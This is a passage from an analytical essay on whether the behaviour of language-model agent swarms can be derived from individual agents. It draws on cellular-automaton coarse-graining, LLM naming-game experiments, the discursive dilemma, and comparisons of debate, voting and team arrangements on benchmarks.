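They answer the objection about finite systems by saying that physicists need infinite ones to understand real materials. Phase transitions, for instance, strictly exist only in the infinite limit. This is a good point about explanation, but it does not make the outcome of any finite run uncomputable. The infinite lattice is also not strongly emergent in the sense of being subject to an extra law, because the interactions and the fixed edge alone determine which arrangements have the lowest energy.

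### Predictable summaries of unpredictable systems

A forecaster seldom needs the state of every part. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked how much easier prediction becomes when only a coarse description is needed. They divided a row of cells into blocks of equal length and replaced each block with one symbol. Then they checked whether a fixed rule could predict the symbols from earlier symbols alone. This is Carroll and Parola's condition for an emergent theory, and Israeli and Goldenfeld required it to hold exactly for every starting row.

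Rule 146 is one of their successes. A cell becomes black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting pattern looks random. But if the cells are grouped in threes, and a block counts as black only when all three of its cells are black, then the blocks, checked every three steps, follow Rule 128. Under that rule, a block stays black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black, so solid black regions shrink steadily from both ends. If a row contains one solid stretch of 300 black cells, lined up with the blocks and with no other black block anywhere, the last black block disappears after exactly 150 steps. We can work this out without a simulation, but nobody knows how to predict the changing cells around the stretch without one.

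In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small piece of Rule 146's starting row without altering any block symbol. The blocks developed exactly as before, so the summary left out a change that spread without limit through the detailed pattern. The paper also covers Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is free. Dividing the road into pairs of cells gives a coarse rule with three symbols, for empty road, half-full road and jams.

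Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules, but that number overstates how much becomes predictable, because a coarse rule can be as complicated as the original or carry almost no information. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and they count it and its mirror images as the only rules of the 256 proven to be irreducible. The easily predicted summary they found for Rule 110 tracks the block 01010, which the rule never produces, so the summary is blank after one coarse step. Rule 146 has a more useful summary, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible. They therefore constructed an artificial but valid example of a system that is proven irreducible and still has a useful summary. Each cell carries a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128, and a forecaster can ignore the letters and predict the digits. It is also doubtful whether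 Rule 110 should be called irreducible at all. As Wolfram notes, the ability to carry out any computation depends on suitable starting rows and does not determine how long a particular result takes from a particular start.

Rule 30 is among the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain. They suspect that they lacked the computing power, since the number of possible summaries grows very fast with the length of the blocks. Some facts about Rule 30 are still easy to forecast. Of the first billion cells in its centre column, 500,025,038 are black, so anyone would expect about half of the next billion to be black, even though nobody can name the colour of a distant cell without doing the computation. (Whether the share tends to exactly one half is another of Wolfram's prize questions.) Similarly, *Prediction* (2010) describes an office room containing some $10^{25}$ gas molecules.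 Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the pressure in the room is easy to predict.

Even when a swarm's path is unpredictable, a group-level variable may or may not be predictable. Bedau compares the Game of Life with 2-2 Life, in which birth and survival both require exactly two living neighbours. Nearly every starting pattern in 2-2 Life grows into a spreading, disorderly mixture of living and dead cells, even if a few of the starting cells are changed. In the Game of Life, changing one cell can decide whether a pattern dies down or keeps growing. One swarm can have both kinds of variable. In Ashery and colleagues' letter game, an older model predicted that a group would agree, but which letter it would agree on could depend on a few early draws. Researchers therefore have to check each variable separately to see whether its present value is enough to predict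 its next one.

### Why two runs of the same swarm differ

Unlike a cellular automaton, a swarm of language-model agents usually doesn't repeat itself exactly when started again from the same files. The most obvious reason is that the models choose each word partly at random. If one early word differs between two runs, it enters the next agent's prompt, and the runs can diverge from there.

Timing has the same effect. Suppose two agents work at the same time and both write to a shared file. In one run, the first agent finishes earlier and the second reads its note before acting. In the next run, the order is reversed. Neither agent's rule has changed, but each has received different input.

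The arithmetic can also differ between runs. Operators often try to remove the randomness by setting the *temperature*, which controls how random the draw is, to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable word. Outputs can still vary because computers round numbers, which makes the total depend on the order of additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$. The answer is 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

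In a September 2025 blog post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab says the main reason identical runs can give different outputs is that the load on the server varies. Many engineers had blamed the order in which parallel calculations finish. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which affects rounding. When two candidate words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference is enough to change which one is chosen. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's page, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, and a single output once the arithmetic no longer depended on the batch. It puts the overhead of that fix at about 34%.

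Batching can also produce a false sign of strong emergence. A busy swarm changes the load on its server, so an agent's answers may shift slightly with the number of other agents even when its prompt stays the same. An investigator has to keep the batch size fixed, or use arithmetic that does not depend on it, before drawing any conclusion about the group.

Because runs differ, a forecast for a swarm has to be a distribution over runs, such as "M wins in 70% of runs and Q in 30%". A single run that ends on Q hardly counts against this forecast. The 24 agents in a letter game influence one another, so a complete game gives only one observation of which letter wins, however many agents take part.

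### How many runs it takes

This makes rare outcomes expensive to study. Suppose a swarm fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this number to be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, the right-hand side is about 298.1, so the tester needs 299 runs. With only 100 runs, the tester would miss the failure 37% of the time. For small $p$, the required number of runs is close to $3/p$, so detecting a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs takes about ten times as many runs, or 2,995.

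If all 299 runs succeed, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Measuring the rate takes more runs than detecting a failure. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 runs.

Each of these is a run of the whole swarm. If 1,000 agents each take 50 actions, and each action takes one call to the language model, then 299 runs require almost 15 million calls. A change of model or harness may alter the failure rate, and then the tester has to start again. Measuring how single agents respond and calculating the group's behaviour from that could take far fewer calls, though the tester would still need some full runs to check the calculation.

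## Stating what is to be reduced to what

Whether anyone can calculate a swarm's behaviour from measurements of single agents depends on which behaviour and which measurements they mean. One example is M's advantage over Q in the letter game. Ashery and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) wrote that this kind of bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents", and their tests support this. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, then reproduced group biases of the same kind from measurements of single agents. (Ariel Flint Ashery is the first author of both papers.) Both papers are right, because Ashery and colleagues meant agents with empty memories, whereas Flint and colleagues measured how an agent chooses with each memory it could have.

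The question of whether a group's behaviour is reducible has no answer until someone specifies what counts as a part, which group-level variable is at issue, over what period, how accurate the prediction must be, and what information about individuals the prediction may use.

### The five choices

A part could be the bare language model, the model together with its harness, or a whole team of agents. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the letter game's code cuts an agent's candidate letters down to the last one that matched, which makes later matches on that letter more likely whatever the model does. Some of the agreement therefore comes from outside the parts if each part is a bare model, but if the harness is included, the trimming belongs to the individual rule and the agreement may still reduce to that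 rule. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that the trimming treats all letters alike, so it cannot fully explain why M beats Q.

The letter game also has several group-level variables: whether the group agrees, which letter a particular run ends on, and the fraction of all runs that M wins. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether consensus in naming games among GPT-4o agents reflects collective reasoning, systematic bias or random sampling. A single run is not enough to distinguish bias from chance. Ashery and colleagues ran the two-letter game 40 times with each model to find which letter had the advantage.

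The period matters because a group may change what it agrees on. When Ashery and colleagues started groups of Llama 3.1 agents with every agent's memory full of Q, the groups switched to M without any outside pressure. "The group agrees on Q" was therefore true in the early rounds but false later.

As for accuracy, predicting that M will win more often than Q is much easier than predicting that M will win 80% of runs, give or take five points. The individual measurements have limited accuracy too. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with an unbiased choice but also with any true rate from about 49.8% to 51.8%, so the test could have missed a small bias.

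For example, the following claim settles all five points, and an experiment could show it to be false: in groups of 24 Llama 3.1 agents with five-round memories, a tester who knows one agent's probability of naming M for every possible memory can predict, to within ten percentage points, the fraction of runs that M wins within 30 rounds.

### Four levels of information about an agent

The last of the five choices causes the most confusion. Let $a$ be an agent's action, $o$ what its prompt currently shows about the other agents, and $h$ its history, meaning its earlier actions and the agents it met earlier.

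| Level | What the tester knows | In the letter game |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated behaviour | $P(a)$ when the prompt contains nothing about other agents | How often an agent with an empty memory names M |
| Response function | $P(a \mid o)$ | How often it names M after a partner has just named M, and after a partner has just named Q |
| Response given history | $P(a \mid o, h)$ | How often it names M for each possible memory |
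| Full agent in the group | Everything the agent receives and does during a run with the others | A log of its prompts, random draws and letters |

Averaging the responses for each history, weighted by how common each history is, gives the response function. The responses for individual histories cannot be recovered from that average. A behaviour can therefore fail to reduce to the response function but still reduce to the responses for each history.

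The simplest test is enough for agents that cannot take any earlier round into account, because each would go on choosing in a group as it does alone. Such agents have a memory length of zero, a case that *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) leaves out when it compares naming games with different lengths of memory.

### The letter game at each level

Isolated behaviour is sometimes enough to predict what the group will do, even when agents have memories. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, single agents with empty memories overwhelmingly named A, and the groups settled on A. When the choice was between Q and M, single agents of all four models showed no detectable preference, yet the groups favoured one of the letters.

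The agents may have had a slight preference, too small for the test to detect, which the group amplified. In the older naming-game model, a built-in bias towards one name quickly leads the whole population to adopt it. But Flint and colleagues found cases that amplification cannot explain. They used pairs of words instead of letters, and tested Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more favoured "gay". With "her" and "his", agents of all four models behaved almost identically when alone, but groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents on "his". A formula that uses only the agents' behaviour in isolation could not correctly predict all four outcomes.

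For the letters Q and M, a simple response function gives the wrong answer. Ashery and colleagues measured the choices of Llama 3.1 agents that had played exactly one round. If we average over the letter the agent itself had played, it named M 97.05% of the time after a partner had named M, and 0.4% of the time after a partner had named Q. Suppose that agents always responded like this. If a share $x_t$ of them names M in one round, the expected share in the next is

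$$x_{t+1} = 0.9705\,x_t + 0.004\,(1-x_t).$$

The forecast share of M falls slowly from one half towards 0.12. These agents copy their last partner almost perfectly, but they slip from M to Q more often than from Q to M. In the real groups, however, M had the advantage.

The advantage appears when the tester includes more of the agent's history. Agents that had failed twice, first playing M against a Q and then Q against an M, named M next 84.8% of the time. If the letters were interchangeable, agents with the mirror-image memory (Q against an M, then M against a Q) would name Q just as often, but they did so only 45.1% of the time. Across the eight most likely two-round memories, agents named M 56.3% of the time. The lean toward M also appears when the tester looks only at what the agent's last two partners played. Agents whose partners played Q and then M named M 89% of the time, while agents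 whose partners played M and then Q named Q only 65% of the time.

A lean in the third round does not yet say which letter will win. To find that out, Flint and colleagues simulated the group. Each remembered round leaves one of four records, since the agent and its partner each named one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five rounds therefore has

$$1+4+4^2+4^3+4^4+4^5=\frac{4^6-1}{3}=1{,}365$$

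possible memories. For each of them, Flint and colleagues obtained the model's probability of choosing each word. Their simulation pairs two agents at random, looks up the probabilities that go with their memories, draws a word for each, adds the result to both memories and repeats. It never calls the language model.

To check the method, they compared the stored probabilities for Phi-4 agents with three-round memories with 1,000 real answers for each of the 64 full memories. Four of the 64 differed at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about three. They also compared simulated groups with groups of real language-model agents, using two models and three word pairs, and each word won at close to the same rate in both kinds of group. This second comparison is imprecise because each point came from only 50 real runs, or 20 for Llama 3.1, and a percentage based on 50 runs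 can easily be off by ten points. The check also didn't include Q and M.

This is still good evidence that the bias can be derived from individual agents' responses given their history. The derivation is a simulation, so the bias may still be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, though Flint and colleagues also have equations for very large groups. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the same kind of table for agents with five-round memories. The models in these checks are all well behind current ones, but a tester could build such a table for any model that plays this game.

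The table can be much smaller if the harness stores less. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), a listener's prompt contains a proposed word and the list of words the listener already holds, and the listener answers yes or no. Two rates then describe how it departs from the older model: how often it says no to a word on its list, and how often it says yes to a word not on it.

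Free conversation is harder to test because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ ten-word messages, and nobody can test an agent's response to each. The tester can measure responses to a sample of messages and hope that the sample is representative. The tester can also run the full agent inside the group and log its responses, but the log comes too late to forecast the group's behaviour.

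### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to a letter. They filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter and introduced committed agents, which always named the other. The whole group adopted the committed agents' letter if there were enough of them, and otherwise ended in a mixed state. It took more committed agents to displace the letter that had the advantage in ordinary games.

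The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 (16 of 24 agents, a majority). In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. For every model except Llama 3, Ashery and colleagues counted only groups that switched within 30 rounds, so a later deadline might give lower thresholds.

This difference between the two letters appears only once agents have a history, since agents with empty memories name both equally often. A Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on Q and then met an M switched to M 93.6% of the time, whereas one that had matched on M and then met a Q switched to Q 84.1% of the time.

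### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg mainly object that the models had probably read about such games in training and could be reproducing what they had read. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting that everyone would converge.

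Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the models had recognised a different game. They asked several models, five times each, whether the opponent was one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. The advice to repeat a successful choice suits a game with one opponent. If agents in a population followed it rigidly, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would not reach agreement. A memorised script that ends in stable agreement also doesn't explain why committed agents can overturn that agreement.

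The reply makes a good case that the models were not reciting the group's outcome. It doesn't show that their individual rule is independent of training data, but reducibility doesn't depend on that. If a rule learned from textbooks and a rule worked out on the spot give the same response probabilities for every memory, they produce the same distribution of group outcomes. The rule's origin matters more for drawing conclusions about human conventions. Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent when it arises from local interactions without a central institution, and such a convention can still be fully derivable from the agents' responses.

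### The discursive dilemma

Information about individuals can also be too narrow. Suppose three agents are deciding whether to release a piece of software. All accept that they should release it if and only if it has passed its tests and the client has approved it.

| | It passes its tests | The client has approved it | Release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
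| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the group, by majority vote, accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A harness can avoid the contradiction by taking a majority vote on each condition and inferring the conclusion from the results. The group then releases the software, although two of its three members voted against releasing it.

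If agent 3 changes its answer about the client to no, it answers no in all three columns. The votes on release are still one yes and two noes, but a majority now answers no on whether the client has approved, so the group does not release the software. The votes on release therefore do not determine the group's verdict on release, although all nine votes and the harness's rule together do.

List and Pettit (2006) argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that this is generally true of groups that reach rational judgments. The group's judgments supervene on the members' judgments "setwise" and not "proposition-wise". They take this to preserve the view that group agency is not mysterious. Isolated behaviour may even be enough here, as long as the tester asks each agent about all three propositions, because the agents can vote without seeing one another's answers.

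In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit use the theory of combining judgments to argue that some group agents do not reduce to their members. Alexander and Morley reply in *Accounting for groups* (2021) that the axioms behind this argument cannot naturally be read as descriptions. That objection is serious for a committee of people, which may follow no fixed rule when it makes a decision, but when a swarm's harness combines the votes, anyone can read the rule in the code.

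### Subtracting the separate agents from the group

Some definitions of emergence already specify which information about individuals counts. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) says that a system has an emergent property when the group meets a specification that some agent fails individually, or fails one that every agent meets individually. In one of its examples, two agents in adjoining rooms each have to reach a target in the other room. Each would succeed alone, but together they arrive at the only door at the same moment and neither ever gets through. The blockage is emergent by this definition, even though the agents' behaviour in isolation is enough to predict it. Neither agent's rule takes the other's position as input, so plotting their separate routes and timings on one map shows that they meet at the door.

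Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, compare sets of states instead. They build on a 2003 proposal by Kubik and define the emergent states as

$$L_\xi = L_{\text{whole}} - L_{\text{sum}}.$$

$L_{\text{whole}}$ contains every state the interacting system passes through from a given start until a state repeats. To obtain $L_{\text{sum}}$, one runs each agent alone from its own starting position, lists the states it passes through, and overlays the lists in every combination. Subtracting $L_{\text{sum}}$ from $L_{\text{whole}}$ leaves the states the group reached that no combination of separate agents could have produced.

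Their main example has five ducks and five geese on a grid of 64 cells. A bird on its own flies at a constant velocity. When other birds are present, it steers away from close neighbours, matches the velocity of nearby birds of its own kind and stays near them. In one run the system passed through 12 different states before it began to repeat. Only the starting state was in $L_{\text{sum}}$, and the birds formed a flock in ten of the other 11.

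These states are emergent only relative to how birds behave in isolation. The steering rules specify how a bird responds to its neighbours, and a simulation can compute the flock's behaviour from them, as Szabo and Teo's did.

The definition works badly for agents that choose at random, because it depends only on which states are possible, not on how probable they are. In the letter game, an agent with an empty memory may name either letter. If a state is only a list of 24 letters, combining the choices of separate agents gives all 16,777,216 lists, including the one in which everybody names M. Agreement would then not count as emergent, although 24 separate agents would all name the same letter only about once in eight million attempts. If the state includes the agents' memories, every state after the first round counts as emergent, since an agent alone never acquires a memory of a partner.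 For language-model agents, a tester has to compare how often outcomes occur with and without interaction.

Cost is another obstacle. Szabo and Teo report these average sizes for the three sets:

| Birds | $L_{\text{whole}}$ | $L_{\text{sum}}$ | $L_\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 12 |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 9 |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 23 |

The calculation for ten birds took about an hour, and nearly all of that time went on combinations the birds never came close to reaching. In the worst case, $n$ moving agents with $s$ internal states each, on a grid of $c$ cells, have $\binom{c}{n}s^n$ possible states as a group and $c^n s^n$ when their separate states are laid over one another. For ten birds on 64 cells, the positions alone give about $1.5\times10^{11}$ states in the first case and $1.2\times10^{18}$ in the second.

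Szabo and Teo therefore propose a shortcut that skips $L_{\text{sum}}$. They measure how far the rules about neighbours have moved the system from its starting state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and count a state as emergent if the distance exceeds a threshold, usually 0.1. This let them handle 1,024 birds on a grid of 16,384 cells in about nine hours. But it also changes the definition of emergence. It can miss a state just under the threshold that separate birds could never produce, and count a state far above it that they could.

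## Comparing connected agents with the same agents kept apart

Another test is to run the same agents many times together and many times apart, and see which outcomes become more or less common. This takes less work than Szabo and Teo's test and suits agents that choose at random. It does not require measuring how an agent responds to each possible message or memory.

The comparison is fair only if both arrangements have the same computing budget. Five agents that answer a question and then revise their answers twice call the language model 15 times, and one agent with 15 calls to spend might do just as well. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose measuring the gain from collaboration as

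$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S},$$

where $\Phi_M$ is the connected group's score and $\Phi_S$ is the best score a single agent can reach on the same total budget without collaborating. If $\Gamma$ stays above 1 when the test is repeated, they credit the collaboration. They call this synergy, meaning only that the group does better than the single agent, and not that several agents jointly carry information that none carries alone.

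The comparison depends a lot on whether the single agent uses its budget to work longer on one answer or to start again many times and combine the results. Each of the following controls rules out a different explanation for a group's success.

| Control | How it works | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the whole budget | A single agent gets as much computation as the group | The group only had more computation |
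| Independent agents with a vote | Agents answer separately and the most common answer wins | Individual errors cancelled out |
| Best of many separate runs | Agents work separately and the tester keeps the best result | More attempts gave more chances of a lucky one |
| Shared surroundings without messages | Agents act in the same world but cannot talk | The agents succeeded by talking |

The best of many separate runs can be hard for a connected group to beat. If an agent solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. But someone has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the attempts are programs that can be checked with tests and hard when they are forecasts of next year's sales.

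### What a vote achieves without contact

Suppose five agents separately answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability 0.7. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.309+0.360+0.168 = 0.837.$$

So the group is right 83.7% of the time, although no member does better than 70%, which shows that a group can outperform every one of its members even when they don't interact.

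This calculation assumes that the agents make their errors independently. If all five always fail on the same questions, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent. Copies of one model are likely to fall somewhere in between, because they find the same questions hard. If each copy is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half, it still averages 70%, but the majority is right 99.1% of the time on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, or 74.6% overall. To predict the vote, a tester therefore needs to know an agent's accuracy on each question, not just its average score, but can still get this information by testing the agent in isolation.

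When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win even if most agents get it wrong. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a limit on how often a vote goes wrong when $N$ independent agents all have the same probabilities of giving each of $K$ answers. Let $\Delta$ be the right answer's lead over the next most likely one. If $N > K/\Delta^2$, then

$$P(\text{the vote is wrong}) \le e^{-(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1)^2}.$$

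If each agent gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the vote of 1,000 such agents is right more than 99% of the time. The bound is loose, and in this example it applies only to groups of more than 100. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, a large group's vote will almost always pick it.

### Debate compared with voting

In multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, usually for a fixed number of rounds, and then vote. To find out how much the debate contributes, Choi and colleagues also counted the votes on the agents' first answers, before any debate. They tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and separately five copies of Llama 3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine. In some debates each agent read all the others' answers, in others it read only a few,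 and in others a central agent combined the answers.

| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst form of debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |

On average, voting alone improved accuracy more than debate did, and it used less computation. For Qwen, the difference comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate setup with the best overall average was right 76% of the time. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and that debate setup 73.4%. Debate did slightly better on some of them, such as commonsense questions.

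Comparing the vote with the formula for independent errors gives an idea of how much the agents' errors overlapped. Single Qwen agents were right 78.8% of the time on HellaSwag, a test of how short passages continue. If their errors had been independent and the questions equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 93% of the time, but the actual vote was right 80.3% of the time. In arithmetic, the vote did better than the 95% given by the formula, probably because wrong answers seldom match, so two correct answers out of five can be enough to win.

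Choi and colleagues explain the weak effect of debate with a model of how agents change their minds. Each agent has a positive number for every possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability proportional to that answer's number. After each round, it adds one to the relevant number for each answer it reads, including its own. Take an agent with 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, and let it read five answers, each right with probability 0.7. On average 3.5 of them are right, so the agent's expected probability of being right in the next round is

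$$\frac{7+3.5}{10+5}=0.7,$$

the same as before. The general case works the same way. If the agent's numbers add up to $S$, its probability of being right is $p$, and it reads $n$ answers that are right with average probability $p$, the new expected value is $(Sp+np)/(S+n)=p$.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. In a particular debate, four right answers out of five raise the agent's probability to 11/15, and two right answers lower it to 9/15. But these changes cancel out on average, as long as the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is.

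The martingale result applies to individual agents, and a vote can still be less accurate after the debate than before it. Suppose all five agents end up giving the same answer. If each is still right 70% of the time, the vote is also right 70% of the time, down from 83.7% before the debate, because the agents now make the same errors.

The theorem depends on the assumption that agents only count answers and ignore the arguments for them. If right answers come with better arguments, and agents can recognise a better argument, their accuracy should rise from round to round, which the theorem doesn't rule out. The models in the experiments showed little sign of this improvement. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed fairly level on most benchmarks and fell on formal logic. When Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, accuracy on formal logic rose from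 50% to 68% after five rounds of debate, but this method needs the answer key. Rules that drew agents towards the majority's answer also improved on ordinary debate, though not enough to match the plain vote on average.

Both models are small, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two benchmarks, and the vote again did about as well as the best debate. When they assigned Qwen2.5-7B agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote scored 82.4%. Debate could help newer models more if they are better at recognising a good argument.

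### Teams on tasks with many steps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested five arrangements on six benchmarks that, unlike exam questions, require agents to divide up work or use tools. One arrangement was a single agent, and another was a group of agents that worked separately, with their answers joined in a final step. In the other three, agents debated, worked under a coordinator, or had a coordinator but could also contact each other directly. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The study covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

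These are the average percentages of tasks completed in three of the arrangements:

| Benchmark | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysing companies) | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (searching the web) | 31.8 | about 21 | about 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
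| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Coordination helped most with financial analysis, where agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time and a coordinator could combine their findings. It did the most harm in PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Debating agents scored 34.7% on the web tasks and 66.4% on the office tasks, slightly better than a single agent on both. Across all benchmarks and team arrangements, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3%.

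The column for separate agents shows that most of the gain in the financial result was possible without contact. Coordinated agents scored 28 points more than a single agent, and agents with no contact scored about 20 points more. Fan and colleagues' ratio, $\Gamma$, is about 1.8 when one agent is the baseline and 1.15 when separate agents are. However, these separate agents are not the voting control, because the final step joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor results elsewhere may therefore come from a bad way of combining answers rather than from the lack of contact.

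The budgets may also not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) at about 4,800 per trial. But they also report that coordinated teams had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, with almost the same success rate, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps messages between agents did not count towards the matched budget. If so, some of the gain in finance may come from extra computation, and the losses in PlanCraft are more striking because they occurred despite it.

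Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula to predict a team's success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single-agent score, and measures of coordination such as how many messages the agents sent. On combinations left out of the fitting, it accounted for 37% of the variation in success rates ($R^2=0.373$). A formula with only capability, tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the other measures added very little. The full formula was better at choosing between arrangements, picking the best one for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for guessing and 54% for a rule based on capability alone. However, those combinations came from benchmarks already used in the fitting, and the formula predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark not used in the fitting.

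One of Kim and colleagues' rules uses only how well a single agent performs alone. Under this rule, extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, though each arrangement of agents was tested on only 20 tasks per pairing. It failed on Workbench, where single agents completed 62.9% of the tasks and debate still helped slightly. The evidence that a high single-agent score reduces the benefit of more agents also became much weaker once Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six benchmarks.

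### Removing messages but keeping the shared world

Agents can influence one another without communicating directly, through what they build or leave behind. Biologists call this stigmergy, and a standard example is an ant following a trail left by other ants. Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT looked for it among language-model agents in SwarmWorld, a simulated environment that Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) summarises. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, 200 agents started as equals on a map of 72 by 54 cells. They gathered materials such as chitin and cellulose, built devices and wrote programs to control them. The researchers then removed the agents and scored how well the devices kept services running through droughts, pollution and storms.

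They compared four conditions:

| Condition | Messages, notes, teaching and trade | Copying other agents' programs | Shared world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | No | Yes | Yes |
| No explicit culture | No | No | Yes |
| Isolated search | No | No | No |

For the isolated search, which served as a control, the researchers put each of 100 agents in its own world and used the best result on each measure. Soha reports an average score of 0.0446 for the shared world without explicit culture and 0.0356 for the isolated search. The shared world still scored about 25% higher, even though its agents could neither talk nor copy one another's programs. They could see when a resource had run low or another agent had built a new machine, and adjust their behaviour.

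Much of the reuse of technology did not depend on messages either. According to Envisioning, reuse mostly began when an agent observed an existing device. In one case Soha describes, an agent copied the program of a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed the new version in its own device. Agents also specialised, with some roaming to explore and others staying near the devices to build and maintain them. Downes (2026) quotes the paper as saying that nobody had assigned these roles.

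According to Envisioning, explicit cultural mechanisms such as messages and teaching increased collaboration, but whether they made the technology work better depended on the outcome measured and the timescale. Contact of any kind was also less useful for finding the single best device, where isolated search remained competitive. In the passage Downes quotes, the paper claims only "a bounded form of swarm advantage", which is greatest when performance depends on building and maintaining a whole set of technologies.

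The 25% advantage is hard to attribute to interaction alone, because a shared world contains the work of 200 agents and an isolated world contains the work of only one. Depending on how the score counts devices, part of the advantage may come from having more of them in one place. A tester could check this by putting devices built by isolated agents together on one map and exposing them to the same storms. The connected agents may also have had more opportunities to make decisions. Soha says that the isolated agents had equal opportunities, but if this means equal opportunities per agent, the 100 isolated agents had only half as many in total as the 200 connected ones.

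### Interaction that matters can still be derivable

If connected and separated agents produce different results under fair conditions, contact between the agents affected the outcome. The result may still be derivable from the individual agents. In the letter game, connected groups favour M although separate agents show no clear preference, yet Flint and colleagues derived group biases of this kind from one agent's responses. A difference therefore shows only that forecasting the group's behaviour requires more than knowing how the agents behave in isolation.

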